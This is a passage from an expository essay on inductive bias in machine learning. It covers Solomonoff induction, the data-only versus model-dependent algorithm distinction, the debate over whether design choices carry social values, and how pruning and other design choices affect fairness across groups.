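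Natural selection here works exactly like Bayesian updating, with the initial population as the prior. Real evolution didn't start from an even spread of functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones, so chemistry may have supplied an initial bias. Calling the laws of chemistry "data" would broaden the word beyond examples that a learner has learned from.

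### A prior over all programs

If some bias has to come first, we can ask whether one bias is better than all the others. The best-known candidate is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by considering every possible computer program.

1. Choose a programming language and generate a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of L bits then has probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it.
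2. Rule out the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Let the remaining programs predict the next digit, and weight each prediction by its program's probability.

This is a preference bias, because it excludes no program in advance but favours short ones. It also limits how much worse Solomonoff's method can do than any other prediction program. Let the loss for each digit be log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the digit that occurred. If another prediction program is L bits long, Solomonoff's method gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that program gives it, so its total loss is at most L bits greater, however long the sequence. Compared with a 1,000-bit program, the extra loss over a million digits averages at most 0.001 bits per digit.

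The guarantee depends on the programming language because the language determines how long each program is. An interpreter of fixed length can translate between languages, so the effect of the choice of language becomes negligible over a long enough sequence. For a short sequence, however, that choice can determine the predictions. In a language with a one-word command for f₂, Solomonoff's method would assign f₂ a higher probability than f(x) = x after the same three observations.

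### Short relative to what?

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring the length of a program relative to the information a learner already has. In their example, *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but someone with internet access can retrieve it with a short command. Someone who has memorised it needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*".

In their version, programs can consult a store of existing information, q, which might include the whole web. Let x be the data to predict and p a rival predictor's code. They prove that

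loss with access to q − loss of the rival ≤ information that p contains about x beyond what is in q,

apart from a constant that depends only on the reference computer. A rival whose code contains next year's share prices could do much better, but nobody has access to it. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even by using randomness.

This gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x to f₂ without relying on a universal standard of simplicity. With the information they have now, people can easily write a program that chooses f(x) = x after the first observation. A program that chose f₂ before seeing all three points would have to contain information equivalent to the points it hadn't seen.

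Their version allows for much of the objection that bias is only older data. The store can contain everything people have written and every model they have trained, so most of a modern learner's bias could come from there. But the learner's preference for short programs that use the store did not come from data. Researchers have trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction, and these networks do well on inputs they haven't seen. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the synthetic data alone can't explain this success, because the same data are compatible with any behaviour on new inputs.

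### Why no prior is universal

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction avoids the need for restrictive assumptions. A universal method should eventually learn every sequence that a computer can generate, and a computer should be able to run it. Putnam argued that no method can meet both requirements, because a computer could use any method it can run to generate a sequence that always does the opposite of what the method predicts.

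Solomonoff induction does not meet the second requirement, because no program can calculate its predictions exactly. Doing so would require determining whether another program will ever produce more output, which no program can do in general. A computer can calculate a series of approximations that converge on the exact predictions, but nobody can tell how close the current one is. In practice, someone has to stop the calculation and use the latest approximation. If a fixed rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary program, and there is a sequence that it will never learn.

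Proponents of Solomonoff induction often treat it as a gold standard for practical methods to approach. Sterkenburg replies that this standard rules out almost nothing, because any computable learner counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of programming language and time limit. Choosing a particular language or approximation needs a further argument, which will look like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

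He also questions whether the preference for short programs makes the method reliable. A learner that gives every computable source of data some initial probability can eventually learn any of them, whether or not it gives simpler sources more. This result still depends on a computable process generating the data, which is hard to check.

The information store partly answers this criticism by giving a reason to use the languages and tools a learner already has. But the method still isn't computable. Ebtekar and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem can't guarantee accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. They hope that large neural networks come close to the ideal. Mingard and colleagues found that random networks favour functions that compress well. Sterkenburg considers this a useful discovery about one particular bias, but thinks researchers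 still have to find out which kinds of data suit it.

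## Is the bias part of the algorithm, or a choice its designers make?

In many standard algorithms, a person supplies the inductive bias along with the data. In deep networks, people choose the architecture, optimiser and settings, but nobody explicitly specifies the bias that results from combining them. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such choices involve social values, and whether unfair data is the only cause of unfairness in these systems.

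### Algorithms with two inputs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish data-only algorithms, which take only a training set as input, from model-dependent algorithms, which also take a model. "Model" here means a person's assumptions about the task, such as a hypothesis class or a Bayesian's prior beliefs, not a trained network. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every data-only algorithm has a built-in bias. A model-dependent algorithm produces no output until someone supplies the assumptions.

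Nearest-neighbour classification is a data-only algorithm. It labels a new papaya by a vote among the k most similar papayas already tasted, so the assumption that similar papayas taste alike is part of the method.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is model-dependent. It takes a training set and a class F of rules, and returns the rule in F that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If the n examples come independently from the same source as later cases, its expected error is at most

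error of the best rule in F + √(ln|F| / 2n).

Anti-ERM returns the rule with the most training mistakes. Its expected error is at least that of the worst rule in F minus the same margin.

In the earlier example, F contains the 3²⁰ "and" rules for papayas with 20 features, but the tasty papayas are those that are soft or yellow or both. The best rules in F are wrong 25% of the time. The worst rule labels a papaya tasty if it is neither soft nor yellow, and is wrong every time. With 10,000 examples the margin is 3.3 percentage points, so ERM's expected error is at most 28.3% and anti-ERM's is at least 96.7%.

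Wolpert's theorem, however, gives ERM and anti-ERM the same average performance over all possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how both results can be true. For anti-ERM to do as well as ERM with 10,000 examples, the best and worst rules in F would have to be within 6.6 points of each other, which would make the choice between them almost pointless. In nearly all the worlds that Wolpert averages over, every "and" rule is wrong about half the time, so F contains nothing worth finding. (Wolpert counts only errors on unseen papayas, but in this example that changes the expected error by at most about one point.)

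Cross-validation works the same way, except that its second input is a list of learners. With m candidates and half of the n examples set aside for testing them, its expected error is at most that of the best candidate plus √(ln m / n). With 10,000 examples, this margin is 2.1 percentage points for 100 candidates and only 3.7 for a million. Anti-cross-validation's expected error is within the same margin of the worst candidate's. Whoever writes the list supplies the bias, and if every candidate is bad, cross-validation will return a bad one.

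One objection is that ERM has a bias whatever class it receives, because it relies on past evidence not being misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that we could call this a "meta-bias", but trace it to the definition of the problem. Trusting the examples is provably right if they are independent draws from one source, but the guarantee no longer applies if, say, next season's papayas come from another island.

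Even with their distinction, ERM has a bias once someone has filled in the class, and someone chose that bias before seeing the training set. The choice still needs a justification, and they acknowledge that the search for one eventually leads back to Hume's problem. But the distinction does separate two questions that the slogan "all algorithms are equivalent" conflates. The first is whether ERM makes good use of a given class, which can be shown mathematically. The second is whether the class is a good one, which can be shown only with knowledge of papayas.

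### Which kind is a deep network?

In principle, training a deep network is a form of ERM. The architecture determines the class F, and stochastic gradient descent searches F for a function with few training errors. But F is so large that the ERM guarantee is as useless here as the earlier formula for finite classes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think the hypothesis class represents a deep network's bias. They conclude that deep learning has no clear separation between algorithm and bias, because the optimiser leads to particular functions among the many that fit the data. The guess-and-check experiments support this conclusion, since replacing the optimiser changed how well the same architecture generalised.

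Once its architecture, optimiser, seed and settings are fixed, a deep network is best described as a data-only algorithm with a built-in bias. People still chose all its parts, but they can't determine the bias by inspecting those parts, as they can with a list of "and" rules, so they have to train networks and measure it.

Designers can build in some assumptions on purpose. Sterkenburg's December 2025 paper *Values in Machine Learning* examines a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. LeCun's team used a convolutional architecture because they reasoned that a pattern detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful elsewhere. They also tried to use as few adjustable parameters as possible without weakening the network too much, and cited the VC dimension as their reason.

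The team made other reasonable choices that nothing known about handwritten digits required. They used tanh units and drew the starting weights from a certain range. They also minimised squared error instead of the number of mistakes, because gradient descent needs a smooth loss.

### Do these choices carry values?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson adapts an argument about science and concludes that even an ideal engineer could not make a value-free algorithm for use in the real world.

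1. Data never settle a conclusion that goes beyond them, so every inductive method needs further assumptions, which she calls "canons of inference".
2. Defenders of value-free science allow only canons that aim at truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Philosophers call these epistemic values.
3. But nobody can separate epistemic values from social and political ones without relying on social and political values.
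4. So an engineer's choice of assumptions is never purely epistemic.

Johnson takes the third step from the philosopher Helen Longino and interprets it in two ways. One interpretation concerns people's reasons for preferring a canon. Someone content with the status quo will want new theories to be consistent with accepted ones, while a feminist scientist may value novelty because accepted theories have helped to oppress women.

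The other reading concerns what a canon means in practice in a particular society. US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that didn't account for average differences in their metabolism. Twenty years later, it emerged that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should. One dose for everyone was simpler, but Johnson argues that this kind of simplicity treated the male body as the standard.

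Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too quick. He takes "value-laden" to describe the reasons behind engineers' choices, and points out that an assumption can go beyond the data and still have an epistemic reason. In one of his examples, someone examines a sample of a salt and concludes that all samples of that salt have the same crystal form, because they believe every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The sample doesn't establish this belief, but the person relies on it because they think it is true. LeCun's assumption about pattern detectors is similar.

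Hume's problem suggests that we won't find a deeper justification for such assumptions. But Sterkenburg replies that social values can't provide one either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. He makes a similar point against Ravit Dotan, who argued in 2021 from the no-free-lunch theorems that social values are natural candidates for filling the gap left by the data. Beliefs about which rules are likely to be accurate for a particular task can also fill that gap.

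He still accepts that value judgments enter in practice. Engineers pick a loss function partly for convenience, and theorists assume independent examples partly because it makes the mathematics easier. He leaves open whether convenience is a value in Johnson's sense. But decisions about what problem to solve, which data to use and when a system is good enough clearly involve social values, and he thinks it plausible that they affect the design of the learning algorithm too.

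Sterkenburg's reply succeeds against the argument from underdetermination, because the need for some assumption doesn't show that the assumption is political. But he sets aside Johnson's other main argument, from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest. On that argument, any inductive conclusion may be wrong, so someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

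Johnson's example is a program that recognises human shapes, which might switch on an office light or stop a self-driving car. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that a shape is a person. If missing a person and raising a false alarm are equally bad for the light, the program should switch it on only when the chance is above 50%, so the light stays off. If missing a person is 99 times as bad as a false alarm for the car, the program should brake whenever the chance is above 1%, so the car brakes. More data could improve the 10% estimate, but labelled shapes don't show how much worse one error is than the other.

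Designers also have to decide which standard of fairness to use. Critics said that COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, had different error rates for different groups. Others then showed that people with the same risk score reoffended at about the same rate in each group. Sterkenburg notes that a system generally can't meet both standards.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and that a system flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both. In the first group it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, so 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 16 others, so only 50% do. The error rates are equal, but a flag is more likely to be correct in the first group, and someone has to decide whether equal error rates matter more than equally reliable flags.

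### Does unfairness come only from the data?

The best-known public dispute over this question began in June 2020, when people shared a picture in which a tool for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a blurred but recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network had learned from photographs of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, rejected the idea that biased datasets alone explain the harms of machine learning.

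LeCun was probably right about Senegal. But his example changes only the data, so it can't show whether the learner matters as well.

The philosopher Catherine Stinson, who recounts the dispute in *Fuck the Algorithm*, also distinguishes where a bias is from who is responsible for it. If a dataset contains too few dark-skinned faces, the bias is in the data, but the people who collected the data were not necessarily careless.

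She gives several cases in which accurate data led to unfair results. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was correct, so there was no error in the data to fix.

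A case closer to machine learning arose in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled Britain's A-level exams and an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had given. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, A*, the model could not predict one there, however good the pupil's own record. This was a harmful restriction bias. Grades rose on average at fee-paying schools and fell at state schools in poor areas. Stinson blames the way the model used the schools' past results, which were reasonable to consult in themselves.

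A standard algorithm called k-means can also neglect a small group, even when its data contain no errors. It divides points into k clusters and places a centre in each to minimise the total squared distance from points to their centres. Suppose a region uses it to place two clinics along a road. A hundred people live at kilometre 0, a hundred at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 30. The algorithm puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other near kilometre 11, which leaves the five people about 19 kilometres from a clinic and everyone else within one kilometre. Clinics at kilometres 5 and 30 would leave nobody more than five kilometres away, but would more than double the total squared distance. Stinson cites Ghadiri and colleagues (2021), who altered the objective so that a small, distant group gets its own cluster.

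In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), Hooker argues that designers should consider how training length and privacy methods affect accuracy for groups with few examples. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much any one person's data can change the trained system, usually by adding noise. This protects individuals' privacy but also reduces how much the system can learn from small groups. Stinson says such methods may leave people with disabilities easy to identify, or blur their data so much that it no longer represents them.

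Repairing the data is also difficult. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's view that engineers must know in advance which sensitive attributes will cause harm and must have complete, reliable labels for them. Even then, a system may use other features as substitutes for those attributes. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that perfectly balanced data about people often don't exist, because the data reflect existing inequalities. In such cases, changing the loss or the architecture may be more practical.

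### Removing weights from a network

The clearest evidence for Hooker's view is an experiment on pruning, which removes weights from a network so it can run on cheaper devices. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to classify celebrities in the CelebA photograph collection as blond or not blond.

1. They trained networks for 10,000 steps, with 30 networks for each level of pruning.
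2. Between steps 1,000 and 9,000, they removed the smallest remaining weights every 500 steps, until between 30% and 99% were gone.
3. They compared the errors of pruned and unpruned networks for men and women, and for younger and older people.

The data were the same throughout. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the added errors were spread unevenly across groups. The table shows average error rates before and after this pruning, calculated from the relative changes that Hooker and colleagues report. CelebA labels each face as male or not, and as young or not.

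| Group | All errors | Non-blond people called blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Not male | 7.15% → 8.91% | 4.12% → 4.38% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Young men | 2.28% → 2.46% | 0.81% → 0.85% | 60.5% → 66.0% |
| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.26% | 66.9% → 71.5% |

Hooker and colleagues stress that after pruning, the rate at which non-blond people were misclassified as blond rose by 49.5% for men and by only 6.3% for everyone else. They link this to the training data, in which blond men make up 0.85% of the images and other blond people 14%. In their account, pruning reduces accuracy on rare cases while preserving it on average.

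The experiment's figures only partly fit this account. Total errors rose by about a quarter both for men and for everyone else. False positives among men are mistakes about non-blond men, who are far more common than blond men. For the rare blond men, the rate of misses rose by just 8%, compared with 40% for other blond people. The increase in total errors varied more by age, at 49% for older men and 8% for young men. The experiment therefore shows that a design choice can change how errors are distributed among groups, but a group's rarity alone doesn't predict how much its errors will rise.

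The method of compression matters too. Hooker and colleagues compared the majority prediction of 30 compressed networks with that of 30 uncompressed ones. Pruning, which removed 95% of the weights, changed the prediction on 5,057 images. Quantisation, which keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely, changed it on about 400. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise reports that quantisation affects individual classes much less than pruning does.

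Later results suggest that moderate pruning may do little harm. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tracked a measure of ResNet-18's predictions for individual facial attributes in CelebA. With 90% of the weights removed, the figure for "big lips" fell only from 62.7 to 60.1, but with 99.5% removed it was 31.3. The figure for "black hair" barely changed, from 94.8 to 92.6. Fine-tuning can also have such effects. *Bias in the Machine?* cites work by Degelin and colleagues in which it intensified a system's social bias.

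### Inductive bias without social bias

Every learner that generalises has an inductive bias, but the papaya examples show that this doesn't make every learner unfair to some group. Unfairness also doesn't require an inductive bias. A bank could keep a table of past loan decisions and give the same answer whenever the same applicant returned. The table has no inductive bias, because it never generalises from its examples, but it would repeat any discrimination in them.

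Whether an inductive bias is unfair depends on the task and the people it affects. Stinson points out that alphabetical order is a fair way to form queues at a conference desk, where everyone gets the same service, but an unfair way to hand out something scarce.

Data and inductive bias often produce unfairness together. Johnson mentions the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which every useful learner makes in some form. When a bank trains a system on loan decisions that discriminated against women, this assumption leads the system to discriminate against women who have never applied before. The discrimination comes from the old decisions, but without an inductive bias the system would have no answer for new applicants.

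### Can we divide the credit between data and design?

As with the architecture and the optimiser, we can't generally divide it into percentages, because the effect of a design choice depends on the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes these errors on a minority group:

| Training data | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 6% |
| Few minority examples | 10% | 20% |

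Going from the best case to the worst adds 15 percentage points. If we prune first and then change the data, pruning adds 1 point and changing the data adds 14. If we change the data first, that adds 5 points and pruning adds 10. Pruning therefore accounts for either a fifteenth or two-thirds of the increase, depending on the order. Averaging the two answers would just be a convention for dividing up the 9 points that appear only when both changes are made.

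The same difficulty arises when a system works well. LeCun's 1989 network could read postcodes only because it had both handwritten digits from Buffalo to train on and an architecture suited to images.

*Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, considers whether the problem with Amazon's recruitment algorithm lay in the choice of algorithm, the training data or the position of women in the technology industry, and concludes that people create such problems by how they describe them. That overstates the case. In the invented example, an engineer with the skewed data and the pruned network can halve the error rate by restoring the weights, or cut it from 20% to 6% by balancing the data. The engineer can test both predictions, even though the gains don't add up to a division of blame. Such a division wouldn't settle who is responsible either,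 since people choose the training data as well as the design.
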